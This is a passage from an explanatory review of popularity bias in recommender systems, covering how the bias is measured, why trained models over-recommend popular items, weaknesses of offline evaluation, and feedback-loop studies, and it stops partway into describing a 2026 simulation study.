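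Popularity lift compares a user's recommendations with the same user's history:

popularity lift = (average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of items in the history) ÷ average popularity of items in the history.

If the films someone has watched average 200 plays and the films recommended to her average 300, the lift is 0.5, meaning her recommendations are 50% more popular than her history. A lift of 0 is supposed to mean a good match.

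A popularity lift of 0 can also occur when recommendations match a user's tastes poorly. Suppose half the films a viewer has watched are blockbusters with 1,000 plays each and half are obscure films with 10, for an average of 505. A service that recommended only films with 505 plays would have a lift of 0, although none of them would be as popular as the blockbusters or as obscure as the other films. Schirmer and colleagues object to popularity lift partly for this reason and partly because a single very popular item can greatly change the average.

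They propose comparing the whole range instead. First find the popularity level below which a quarter of the recommended items fall, then check what fraction of the user's history falls at or below the same level. If the two match, the answer is also a quarter. Repeat this at several other levels and average the squared gaps:

popularity calibration error = average of (fraction of recommendations − fraction of history)².

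For the viewer above, half the history falls below the 505-play mark at every level. With levels of 25%, 50% and 75%, the error is (0.25² + 0² + 0.25²) ÷ 3, or about 0.04, so this measure detects the mismatch. Squaring removes the sign, so a researcher has to check separately whether the recommendations are too popular or too obscure. SPREE, the team's method for correcting recommendations, uses the same comparison.

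All these measures use people's viewing history as a stand-in for their taste. That is reasonable when nothing better is available, but the history partly reflects what an earlier recommender showed them, and they may want something different from what they have already watched.

### Recommendations for people with niche tastes

Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019) drew attention to this kind of mismatch in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*. They used a million MovieLens ratings from 6,040 people and counted the most popular fifth of films as popular. They then sorted people by the share of popular films in their histories. The bottom fifth were "niche" users, whose histories were more than half films outside the popular group. The top fifth were "blockbuster-focused" users, whose histories averaged over 85% popular films.

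The researchers trained four collaborative filtering methods on 80% of the ratings and used each to recommend ten films per person. All four gave every group a larger share of popular films than its history contained, and the mismatch was greatest for the niche users. These users had also rated the most films, so the methods had more data on them than on the other groups.

Some of the difference in popularity lift between groups comes from dividing by the average popularity of each user's history. Suppose everyone gets the same list, made up of films that 30% of users have rated. Someone whose history averages 10% has a popularity lift of 2, and someone whose history averages 25% has a lift of 0.2. The list is a worse match for the first person, but dividing by a smaller number makes the difference look larger. The niche group may also include people who like hits but have already seen them,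 since, as Abdollahpouri and colleagues note, people who rate a lot of films eventually run out of popular ones.

A 2021 follow-up, *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems*, found that two methods recommended only films from the most popular category, even to users with the most niche tastes. One was a popularity-ranked list, which recommends popular films by design, and the other was a form of collaborative filtering. In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022), Naghiaei and colleagues reported that about 83% of readers had histories in which at least 20% of the books were unpopular. Most algorithms gave readers with niche or varied tastes mainly popular books, and these readers also received less accurate recommendations.

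Music has been the awkward case. Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, compared three groups of 1,000 users in each of three datasets. With a method that, like GroupLens, finds people with similar histories, the popularity lifts were:

| Users' tastes | Films | Anime | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least mainstream | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
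| Middle | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Most mainstream | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

The results for films and anime match the 2019 pattern, but for music the least mainstream listeners have the lowest popularity lift. Kowald attributes this to repeat listening, which popularity lift doesn't count. If someone has played one obscure band 500 times and five famous bands once each, five-sixths of the bands in her history are famous, so famous recommendations appear to suit her. Predictions were least accurate for the least mainstream group in all three datasets, though for films the gap from the most mainstream group was only 0.08 on a five-point scale.

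The most thorough check is Daniil's doctoral thesis, *Bias in book recommendation* (2026). Daniil re-examined the 2019 film study, a later music study by Kowald and colleagues that had found no clear difference between groups, and the book study. Daniil ran 11 algorithms on all three datasets, with different ways of grouping users and different test procedures. All of these choices affected the results, especially the test procedure.

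The music study let each algorithm choose only from artists that the listener had played, according to data held back for testing. If a listener has eight such artists and the list has ten places, all eight go on it whatever the algorithm does. Popular artists are in more people's held-back data, so they automatically appear on more lists. When Daniil used this procedure on the film data, the correlation between a film's popularity and how often the algorithm recommended it was 0.80 for one form of matrix factorisation. The correlation was −0.05 when the algorithm could choose from every film that the user hadn't rated in the training data, which is closer to what a real service does.

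The way listeners were grouped could also reverse the result. Daniil used another form of matrix factorisation with the more realistic procedure, and first sorted people by the share of popular artists in their histories. Recommendations were 120% more popular than those histories for niche listeners and 87% more popular for blockbuster-focused listeners. When Daniil sorted the same people by a "mainstreaminess" score, which compares each person with a much larger population of listeners, the figures were 66% for niche listeners and 122% for blockbuster-focused listeners.

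Some algorithms recommended artists less popular than those in people's histories. Several of these had accuracy scores of around 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they were recommending almost nothing that people went on to play. Their results therefore don't show that they are free of popularity bias. Daniil ran the algorithms on default settings, and better tuning might have improved their accuracy. NeuMF, a neural method, scored between 0.28 and 0.55, depending on the group. The artists it recommended to niche listeners were nearly five times as popular as those in the listeners' histories.

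The 2019 finding therefore holds up fairly well for films, but for music it depends on who counts as niche. The accuracy gap is more consistent. In Daniil's realistic test on music, the four most accurate algorithms all gave niche listeners the least accurate recommendations, however the listeners were grouped. These tests used old logs and did not include asking listeners whether they minded.

### How concentrated listening and viewing are now

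The data company Luminate, which supplies the figures for the Billboard charts, counted 253 million tracks on audio streaming services at the end of 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* reports that 88% of them had fewer than 1,000 streams during the year, and almost half had fewer than ten. Hypebot, a music-industry news site, reports from the same data that only 29 tracks reached a billion streams.

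*Music streams grew by almost 10% to 5.1 trillion in 2025* (Townsend, 2026) reports that about 541,000 tracks, roughly 0.2% of the catalogue, had between one million and 50 million streams each and together accounted for 49% of all streams.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the Gini coefficient. Even if every track in the bottom 88% had the most streams its band allows, together they would have less than 1% of the 5.1 trillion total, so the Gini coefficient must be at least about 0.87. But the HHI is close to zero. It can't exceed the largest single share, so even if the year's biggest track had 5 billion streams, the HHI would be below 0.001. Streams of recorded music are thus distributed extremely unequally, though no one track dominates, and quoting only one of these measures can make recorded music seem either highly concentrated or highly diverse.

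The Gini figure also needs careful interpretation because services added 37.9 million tracks during 2025, most of which had less than a full year to collect streams. Many tracks may have no audience, however well a service recommends them. Counting by artist instead of by track would raise the HHI, since a star's many tracks would then count as one item.

Measured diversity also depends on the category chosen. Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026) shows that, among the 10,000 biggest tracks in the US, the share of streams going to songs in English fell from 88.8% in 2023 to 87.1% in the early months of 2026. Listening to these tracks has become slightly more varied by language, but the figures don't show whether it has become more or less concentrated on particular songs.

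Luminate reports that Netflix has 57% of US viewing time for streaming originals. This figure measures concentration among services rather than titles, and it would be the same whether Netflix's viewers watched one series or thousands. Older and licensed titles, which Luminate calls library content, outnumber originals on the major US services by about 19,000 to 7,000 and get nearly four times as many viewing hours. The average library title therefore gets about one and a half times as much viewing as the average original, but the average doesn't measure how much of that viewing goes to a few popular titles.

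A skewed distribution alone does not show that recommendation caused it. Hits existed long before recommender systems, and people still find things through friends, advertising, radio and television. After Bad Bunny performed at the Super Bowl in February 2026, Latin music had its biggest week ever in the US, with 2.74 billion streams. Recommenders may well have passed some of that interest on to more listeners, but researchers can't tell from the total how much they contributed and how much came from the broadcast or his latest album. To measure what a recommender adds, researchers have to compare what similar people consume with and without it, as experiments on live platforms do.

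## Why systems trained on past behaviour over-recommend popular items

A recommender trained on data skewed towards popular items often produces recommendations that are even more skewed. In one dataset from Douban, a Chinese website where people rate films, books and music, the most popular 20% of items had 86.3% of all interactions. When Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a matrix factorisation model on this data in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, those items filled more than 99.7% of the places on its recommendation lists.

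At least five things contribute to this, at different points between the log and the finished list.

### Popular items supply most of the data

Some items get more plays or sales because they are better, cheaper or more heavily advertised, or because they appeal to more people. Klimashevskaia and colleagues call this the natural bias in the data. Whoever assembles the training data can add to this bias by including only some users.

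If each interaction counts once in training, about 86% of examples in the Douban data concern the most popular fifth of items. The model therefore learns in detail who likes each popular item but only very roughly who likes any of the others.

Even simple counting favours popular items, as with the "frequently bought together" box in an online shop. Suppose a grocer has records of 10,000 baskets, of which 4,000 contain milk and 30 contain paella rice. Of the 50 baskets that contain saffron, 20 also contain milk and 10 contain paella rice. A rule that picks the item most often bought with saffron will recommend milk. But 40% of all customers buy milk, so saffron buyers are no more likely than anyone else to buy it, whereas they are about 67 times as likely as the average customer to buy paella rice.

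The grocer could correct for this by dividing by how often people buy each product overall. Then a jar of pickled lemons that sold only once, to someone who also bought saffron, would beat the rice, because saffron buyers would appear to be 200 times as likely as average to buy the lemons. That estimate relies on a single purchase, so the grocer also needs a way to be cautious about small numbers.

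### Cautious estimates for rarely seen items

The usual way is to pull each estimate towards a cautious average, and to pull harder when there is less data. Statisticians call this shrinkage. One version adds some imaginary viewers to the real ones:

estimate = (likes + prior mean × k) ÷ (viewers + k).

The prior mean is the share of viewers one would expect to like a title before seeing any data on it, and k is the number of imaginary viewers, so the prior counts as much as k real observations.

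Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 viewers liked a hit, 4 of 5 viewers with tastes similar to Ana's liked a niche title, and the prior mean is 0.3.

| | Data alone | Prior worth 20 viewers | Prior worth 2 viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Niche title | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

With a prior worth 20 viewers, the niche title scores (4 + 6) ÷ (5 + 20) = 0.40, so the hit ranks higher. With a prior worth 2, the niche title scores (4 + 0.6) ÷ (5 + 2) ≈ 0.66 and ranks above the hit. The hit's score hardly changes, because even 20 imaginary viewers are few compared with its 10,000 real ones.

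Shrinkage guards against scores that are high by chance. If a catalogue has 1,000 niche titles that 30% of people like, and five people have watched each one, then about 31 of those titles will have four or five likes by luck. Without shrinkage, all 31 would rank above the hit. But shrinkage also lowers the score of a niche title that deserves 0.8 to 0.40, along with the lucky ones. It raises the scores of obscure titles that nobody liked, but those are still too low to make the list, so fewer obscure titles appear on it overall.

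Weakening the prior helps only if each viewer's data has become more informative. Cutting k from 20 to 2 with no other change brings back most of the titles that scored well by luck. But if a better model picks out similar viewers so well that each one provides as much information as ten did before, the same prior counts as much as 2 viewers instead of 20.

Aridor and colleagues use this reasoning in Appendix C of their Netflix paper, which describes a simple Bayesian recommender, one that combines prior beliefs with data. The value of a title to a viewer is its baseline popularity, μ, plus her personal taste for it. The recommender knows μ but has only a noisy signal, η, of her taste. It recommends the title with the highest score:

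score = μ + w × η, where w = ασ² ÷ (1 + ασ²).

Here σ² measures how much personal tastes vary and α measures how precise the signal is. Precision depends on the quality of the technology multiplied by the amount of data on the title, so α is higher for popular titles. The weight w has the same form as in the example above, where the five real viewers get a weight of 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 with the strong prior and 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71 with the weak one. In the Netflix model, making the technology ten times as good would also raise a weight of 0.2 to 0.71.

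In the worked example both titles shrink towards the same average, but here each title shrinks towards its own baseline, so a popular title starts with a higher score. Suppose a superstar title has a baseline of 1 and the viewer has no special taste for it. A moderately popular title has a baseline of 0, but her taste for it is 2, so she would prefer it by 2 to 1. Even if the signal of her taste is exactly right, giving it a weight of 0.2 means the moderately popular title scores only 0.4, and the system recommends the superstar. With a weight of 0.71, the title she prefers scores 1.43 and is recommended instead.

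A niche title with a fifth as much data, a baseline of −1 and a taste of 3 would be worth just as much to her. The better technology raises its score from −0.86 to 0, which is still too low to outrank the superstar. Aridor and colleagues use this to explain why improvements to Netflix's system should help moderately popular titles most. However, they add that niche titles would gain most once the system was already matching everyone else correctly.

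If the signals are useless, w is 0 and the system recommends the superstar to everybody. Better technology weakens this default but doesn't remove it completely. The model assumes that popular titles have more precise signals, and it doesn't establish that Netflix's far more complicated system works this way. It does show that a recommender can favour hits even when it uses its data correctly, because the superstar is the best guess from the available data even though it is the wrong film for this viewer.

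### How popularity gets into a matrix-factorisation score

In the earlier example of matrix factorisation, each film had two numbers, and the second was roughly how much people liked it in general. All three users had 1 as their second number, so a film's general appeal added the same amount to everyone's score. Ana's numbers were (2, 1). A hit with the numbers (0, 3) would score 3 for her and rank above a little-known film with (1, 0.5), which would score 2.5, even though the hit doesn't match her particular taste.

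That may be the right result if the 3 measures how much people like the hit. But most services learn from plays rather than ratings, so for them the 3 partly measures how many people have played it.

The training objective, which is the quantity that the program tries to improve, is one reason for this. A common objective works on pairs. The program takes a film that a user has played and one that she hasn't, and adjusts the numbers so that the first scores higher. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, work out what this does to an item's vector, meaning its list of numbers. Each play pulls the film's vector towards the vector of the person who played it, so

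total pull on a film ∝ number of plays × average vector of the people who played it.

A hit has a large and varied audience, so the average of that audience is close to the average of all users. Training therefore pulls every hit strongly in nearly the same direction, while it pulls a niche film weakly towards its own few fans. By the end of training, the items are arranged along what Liu and colleagues call a popularity direction. In a model trained on MovieLens data, a film's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.99 with its popularity. The researchers defined this direction as the difference between the most and least popular films, which guarantees some correlation, but not such a close one across the whole catalogue.

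If a user with niche tastes has also played a few hits, the long vectors of those hits pull her vector towards the popularity direction. This raises her predicted scores for all the other hits, including ones she would dislike.

Another source of popularity is weight decay, a standard precaution in which the program slightly shrinks all the vectors at every training step so that they don't grow to fit flukes in the data. Loveland, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering*, show that it treats items unequally. Programs train on one small batch of interactions at a time. For objectives that depend only on the angles between vectors, an item's vector grows when the item is in the batch, but it shrinks at every step regardless. The chance of being in the batch is

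1 − (1 − batch size ÷ total interactions)^(interactions with the item).

If the training data has a million interactions and each batch contains 1,000 of them, a film with 5,000 plays appears in more than 99% of batches and a film with 5 plays appears in about 0.5%. The second film's vector shrinks almost continuously, and its few plays do little to restore it. A score is the product of a user's vector and a film's vector, so a film with a very short vector scores near zero for every user.

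Loveland and colleagues tested this explanation by applying weight decay only to the items in each batch, which removes the unequal treatment. Accuracy was then as poor as with no weight decay. The benefit of weight decay in these models therefore seems to come mainly from the popularity information it adds. Stronger decay made the models better at recommending popular items and worse at recommending unpopular ones, so an engineer who adjusts it for the best overall accuracy is also choosing how much to favour popular items.

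A system that aims for accuracy can over-recommend popular items even when its estimates of a viewer's habits are perfect. Suppose a viewer watches a hit on 70% of evenings and a documentary on the other 30%, in random order. A service that guesses "hit" every evening will be right 70% of the time, while one that randomly mixes its guesses in the same proportions as her viewing will be right only 58% of the time. The more accurate policy therefore never recommends a documentary, even though she watches one every few days.

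### Popularity as the strongest pattern in the scores

Lin and colleagues analysed what comes out of training, the full table of predicted scores for every user and item. A mathematical technique called singular value decomposition splits any such table into layers, from strongest to weakest. Within a layer, each user has one number and each item has one number, and the layer's contribution to a score is

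strength of the layer × user's number × item's number.

Adding up the contributions from all the layers gives the original score. The item numbers in the strongest layer are called the leading singular vector.

In three kinds of model and three datasets, the leading singular vector nearly matched the list of each item's interaction count, with a cosine similarity always above 0.98 (1 is a perfect match). The strongest component of the scores is therefore very close to a popularity ranking, and it contributes to each user's scores by a different amount.

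A tiny invented example shows why this matters. Four people have all watched a hit. Two of them also watched a thriller, and one of the others, Dana, also watched a documentary. The films have 4, 2 and 1 plays. Splitting this table of plays into layers and adding up only the strongest ones gives Dana these scores:

| | Hit | Thriller | Documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's actual plays | 1 | 0 | 1 |
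| Strongest layer only | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Two strongest layers | 1.09 | −0.11 | 0.87 |

With only one layer, the model ranks the films by popularity and scores the thriller higher for Dana than the documentary she watched. Adding the second layer corrects this. Popularity is a real pattern in the table and an accurate summary should include it, so including the first layer isn't a bias. Bias arises when a model loses too much of the other layers.

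Models lose the weaker layers when vectors are too short or training ends too soon. A model can't have more layers than each vector has entries, and engineers keep vectors short to save memory and avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. When Lin and colleagues shortened the vectors in a model of MovieLens data, the strongest layer became more dominant and the recommendations more popular. Training time matters because the strongest layer grows quickly and the others slowly. The share of popular films in the recommendations was highest early in training and then fell, but many of the weaker layers were still far from fully learned at the end. Training for much longer would help, though it takes more computation and can make a model fit its data too closely.

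Lin and colleagues proved that the match with popularity gets closer as the data becomes more skewed, assuming that popularity follows a power law, a common long-tailed distribution. Lyubinin (2025), in *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates*, extended the proof to any distribution of popularity and identified the conditions for it to hold. *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (2023) gives an extreme case for principal component analysis, a closely related method. For one class of data, as the number of users grows, the method ends up with no information about unpopular items. It also predicts each popular item only from itself, so it no longer uses what people did with one item to predict what they will want next.

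### Items that nobody sees

People can play a film only if they notice it. Suppose two films are equally appealing, and 10% of the people who notice either one play it. The first is at the top of the page, where 80% of visitors notice it, and the second is further down, where 10% do. After 1,000 visits, the first film has 80 plays and the second has 10. A model that learns from play counts would treat the first as eight times as appealing. A third film that never appeared on the page would have no plays and look worse than both.

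If the service knew how likely people were to notice each film, it could divide each film's count by that chance. Both films would then score 100 (80 ÷ 0.8 for the first and 10 ÷ 0.1 for the second). Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, point out that the service has to estimate these chances from skewed data, and that the corrected numbers can vary wildly when a chance is very small. The method also can't help the film that never appeared, because there is no data on it to correct.

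Training on pairs makes this worse because it counts a film that a viewer didn't play as less attractive to her than one she did, whether she skipped it or never came across it. It does so even though not watching a film that has been on her homepage for a month is much better evidence of dislike than not watching one she has never heard of. Obscure films suffer most because people are least likely to have come across them.

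Klimashevskaia and colleagues add that people probably give more feedback on things they like, so popular items that are good will collect even more positive ratings. They describe the effects of position and ratings but don't measure their size, which must vary a great deal between services. The feedback loop can also make these effects larger.

### Tests that use the same logs

Researchers and companies usually test a new model offline before trying it on real users. They hide part of the log of past user behaviour, train the model on the rest, and check how many of the hidden items it recommends. Castells and Jannach call the effect of popularity on such tests "a clear self-fulfilling prophecy". If the hidden part is a random sample, the items with the most plays in the training data also have the most plays in the test, so a model that recommends hits scores well. Splitting the log by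 date doesn't remove the problem, because many hits stay popular.

These tests also usually count anything a person didn't play as a wrong answer. A list of ten films a viewer would love but has never come across therefore scores zero, which is worse than a list of nine hits she doesn't like and one she happened to watch.

Tian and Ekstrand (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, used simulations to measure how much this could mislead people. They invented users whose tastes they knew completely, and generated logs in which users were more likely to try the popular items among those they liked. Then they ran the standard test on two recommenders, a popularity-ranked list and a perfect recommender with access to everyone's true tastes. They repeated each simulation 100 times.

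In the version that best matched purchases on the video game service Steam, the perfect recommender won every time on one of four common accuracy measures, 85% of the time on another, only 5% of the time on the third and never on the fourth, which depends on how near the top of the list the first correct item is. In a version based on film ratings, it lost every time on all four measures. But in other versions, including the one that best matched the film ratings, it nearly always won. The result depended heavily on whether people's tastes for different items were related, so these simulations show that the standard test can fail badly, but not how often it does.

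Some newer datasets let researchers check log-based tests against users' real preferences. For KuaiRec, researchers showed 1,411 users of a Chinese short-video app almost all of 3,327 videos and recorded how much they watched. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) ranked more than 100 model set-ups with ordinary log-based tests and again with this fuller data in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*. Models that did better in the ordinary tests tended to do worse on the fuller data. The correlation between the two rankings was negative in every test design, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

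They did the same with MovieLens, using 51 people's stated interest in a large set of films. Results from this fuller data agreed weakly with those from the log-based tests, with a correlation of at most 0.29 for lists of ten films and 0.43 for lists of 100. The model that did best on the fuller data never ranked above 23rd in the log-based tests.

These results are worrying, but they don't show that popularity caused them. Parajuli and colleagues treated the share of a video that people watched as a rating, which may have made some models perform worse in the log-based tests. They also think the agreement on MovieLens could be partly because both datasets emphasise popular films.

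In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, Otero (2026) used a language model to judge films that MovieLens users hadn't rated, based on summaries of their tastes and their past ratings, so that the test no longer had to count those films as wrong. The correlation between a recommender's score and the popularity of its recommendations then fell by about 0.2. When the language model was given only the past ratings, the correlation fell slightly on one accuracy measure and rose slightly on the other. It usually rose for Goodbooks, a dataset limited to 10,000 popular books, where the added judgements could only be of popular items. Counting unrated items as wrong therefore probably does favour popular items, though language models may also favour famous films.

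Offline tests contribute to popularity bias because people use them to choose between models and to set the length of the vectors and the amount of weight decay. If a test rewards recommending popular items, people will tend to choose settings that recommend more of them. Trials on real users may reveal the mistake later, but a model that did poorly offline may never reach that stage.

### When popular items are the right choice

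A popular item may be popular because it is good. Bookshops display bestsellers, and few people would object. If most people agree about quality, popularity is useful evidence of what a particular person will like. It is much less useful when tastes differ, as with the product ratings in the experiment by Bohren and colleagues.

Popular items are also a sensible default for a new user. If 60% of viewers like a hit and the service has no information about this user, its best estimate is a 60% chance that she will like it. Klimashevskaia and colleagues also note that she has probably heard of the most popular films and can say what she thinks of them. But her answers may reveal little about her, because nearly everybody likes those films. Established users may want some familiar titles too, since a list of only obscure films can make them doubt that the service understands their tastes.

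Experiments also support giving popularity some weight. Lin and colleagues added a penalty that weakened the strongest layer of a model's scores. As they increased the penalty, accuracy rose at first because the original model had relied too much on popularity, then fell because the model relied on it too little. Castells and Jannach describe theoretical work on when popularity doesn't spoil comparisons between systems. They also describe later experiments in which tests on biased and unbiased data largely agreed.

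Play counts are still a poor measure of quality on their own. If 100,000 people saw one film on their homepage and 10,000 played it, while 1,000 people saw another and 300 played it, the first is far more popular, but people who saw the second were three times as likely to play it. Even this comparison may be unfair, because the service may have shown the second film only to people who were likely to enjoy it. On social media, false or infuriating posts can be popular because people react to them, and fake accounts can inflate the numbers. Recommending those posts more widely can do harm, which is a more serious problem than an unadventurous list of films.

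Skewed recommendations are therefore not enough to establish popularity bias. Researchers have to show that people would have preferred less popular items to some of the popular ones they were recommended, and they can't do that from the log alone. Asking people about randomly chosen items gives better evidence. Lin and colleagues tested their penalty on two datasets collected this way, and it improved accuracy over ordinary matrix factorisation by about 2% on one and 6% on the other. These gains are modest but good evidence that the original models gave popularity more weight than people's tastes justified.

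A model whose vectors are too short can improve without new information about its users. The recommender in Appendix C, however, already makes the best use of its data. To stop recommending the wrong hit to some viewers, it needs better information about what they like.

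## How the loop between users and recommendations changes concentration over time

A recommender can favour popular items from the first time engineers train it. After that, its recommendations also change the data it learns from. Over repeated rounds, this feedback loop could widen an item's small lead or erase it, depending largely on how the system turns past plays into recommendations.

### A loop with two songs

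Suppose a service has two equally good songs, A with 60 plays and B with 40. Each round, 100 visitors play one song each. Half follow the recommendation, and the other half ignore it and split evenly between the songs.

If the service always recommends the leader, A gets 50 plays from the followers and 25 from everyone else. Its share of all plays rises to (60 + 75) ÷ 200 = 67.5%. If the service instead recommends each song in proportion to its plays so far, A gets 60% of the recommendations in the first round, so it gets 30 plays from the followers and 25 from everyone else. Its share falls to (60 + 55) ÷ 200 = 57.5%.

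| A's share of all plays | Leader always recommended | Recommended in proportion to plays |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| After 1 round | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| After 2 rounds | 70% | 56.3% |
| After 10 rounds | 73.6% | 53.4% |
| In the long run | 75% | 50% |

Under the first rule, A gets 75 plays in every round because a quarter of the visitors go on playing B, so A's share of the running total rises gradually and levels off at 75%. The loop in this example keeps A in the recommended slot without making each recommendation more powerful. B would have done just as well in that slot.

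Other rules fall between these two. If the service recommended songs in proportion to the cube of their plays, A would get 77% of the first round's recommendations and about 64 plays, so its lead would grow. With squares, A would get 69% of the recommendations and just under 60 plays, so its lead would slowly shrink. The ranking rule decides whether the loop amplifies a lead. Services usually sort items by score and show the top ones, which is closer to always recommending the leader. But a personalised service ranks items separately for each person, so the loop may strengthen many local favourites instead of one overall hit.

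An early lead can also protect a worse song. If a fraction r of visitors follow the recommendation, and a fraction p of the rest choose A, then

A's share of plays in a round = (1 − r) × p + r.

Suppose a recommender always suggests the more popular of two items, and A is ahead of B. A keeps its lead as long as more than half of all visitors choose it. If a quarter of visitors follow recommendations, B can overtake A only by attracting more than two thirds of the rest. If half follow them, B can never overtake A, however much better it is.

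### Popularity that people can see

A loop like this can form without a recommender. For the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most recruited through a site for teenagers and young adults.

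The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else went into one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

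Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top. Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and the worlds differed in which songs became hits. Both the inequality and the differences between worlds were greater in the second experiment. The researchers used a song's share of downloads in the independent group as a measure of its quality. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

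Random assignment makes the comparisons within each experiment strong. The comparison between the two experiments is weaker, partly because 36% of participants in the first were female, compared with 74% in the second. Sorting the songs drew attention to the download counts and also gave popular songs the best positions, which must have mattered a good deal, since the median participant listened to only one song.

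The sorted column in Music Lab is close to a popularity-ranked list that updates after every download. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which also have advertising and reviews. However, Music Lab had no personalisation, so it can't show what happens when a system learns each person's tastes.

### When people branch out and sales still concentrate

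Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, analysed a market with two products that follows the formula above, except that customers arrive one at a time and chance affects what they buy. Neither product starts with a lead. Suppose 70% of customers would choose the white product without help, and half of them accept whatever the shop recommends. In about 73% of runs, the white product ends up with 85% of sales. In the rest, the black product gets ahead early by chance, the shop starts recommending it, and the white product ends up with 35%. The recommender usually exaggerates customers' existing preference but sometimes reverses it.

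They also ran a more realistic simulation with 50 customers and 50 products, placed as points on a map. Customers prefer products close to them but don't know about all of them. A recommendation makes a customer permanently aware of a product and briefly makes it more tempting. After 200 rounds without recommendations, Fleder and Hosanagar switched on one of two collaborative filters for another 200. The basic filter recommends whatever similar customers bought most. The discounting filter does the same but marks down products that sell well to everyone. The averages over 1,000 runs were:

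| | No recommender | Basic filter | Discounting filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products known per person | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products bought per person | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

With the discounting filter, each person bought a wider range of products, yet total sales became slightly more concentrated because people were discovering the same products. Later researchers call this combination the diversity paradox. In 17% of runs, however, sales became less concentrated. With the basic filter, people learned about more products but bought fewer different ones, so the paradox appeared in purchases only with the discounting filter.

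The results also depended on how strongly recommendations tempted people. When recommendations only made people aware of products, the basic filter raised the Gini coefficient by 1.4% and the discounting filter lowered it by 1.4%. Customers also found products that suited them better. When recommendations were very tempting, the shop sold more but customers bought products that suited them less well. Customers might still have been better off if following a recommendation saved them enough effort.

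A recommender's effect on concentration also depends on what it replaces. A list of the five best-selling products produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85, higher than either filter did. A shop that replaces its best-seller list with a recommender could therefore spread its sales more evenly, even if adding the same recommender to a shop that made no suggestions would concentrate sales.

### What repeated retraining adds

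A recommender can concentrate sales as soon as a service switches it on. To isolate the loop's additional effect, researchers need to compare a system trained once with one that keeps retraining on user choices it has influenced. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, did this in simulated communities of 100 users, with new items arriving at every step. In one version, they trained each system once, after 50 steps. In the other, they trained it after ten steps and then again at each of the remaining 90.

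One study compared the overlap between similar users' histories with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. Some overlap is desirable, because people with the same taste in films should often watch the same ones. When the systems were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, it stayed above the ideal level under every method except random recommendations, and it kept growing without making users any happier with what they chose. The users who benefited least from the recommendations generally had the most excess overlap.

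Similarity between users and concentration on popular items did not always go together. Matrix factorisation and a method that matched items by their attributes made users about equally alike, but consumption was more unequal under matrix factorisation.

The simulation by Chaney and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the systems that kept learning also started with less data. The simulated users also strongly favored items near the top of the list, choosing the tenth item over the first only if it was more than six times as appealing, although the researchers report that their results held with other position effects.

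Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from a million real MovieLens ratings. For 20 rounds, each simulated user picked one film from a recommended list, with films near the top more likely to be picked, and the system learned from the result. They tested three methods: a popularity-ranked list; a method that finds similar users, as GroupLens did; and BPR, a form of matrix factorisation that trains on pairs of items. With all three, the recommended films became more popular and the lists covered fewer films. These changes were fastest with BPR. Some of the rise in popularity was automatic, because every round added more ratings, so the fall in coverage is better evidence of concentration.

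They also give a formula for the loop. If the data contains D ratings and the recommended films are more popular than the average in the data by an amount θ, then adding K choices from the recommendations raises that average by

K × θ ÷ (D + K).

Suppose the data contains a million ratings, users add 6,000 new choices, and the recommended films average 100 more ratings each than the films already in the data. The average popularity then rises by about 0.6 ratings per film. One round therefore changes little, but many rounds can add up. The formula assumes that recommended films are always more popular on average than those already in the data, so it describes how amplification proceeds but doesn't prove that it must occur.

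The simulation also moved the recorded genre preferences of women, who had supplied about a quarter of the ratings, towards the overall mix. Their recorded preferences moved further from their starting point than men's did, although their real tastes had not changed. The simulated women could add only recommended films to their histories, and Mansoury and colleagues warn that a system trained on such histories may no longer capture what people want.

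### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) built a more realistic loop from records of what people bought and played. The Amazon data came from US customers who volunteered their purchase histories for 2018 to 2020, and the Last.fm data covered listening on the music site from 2006 to 2008. The researchers kept only people who were active for at least three months of each year, which left 1,021 users and 1,448 items for Amazon, and 366 users and 9,254 artists for Last.fm.

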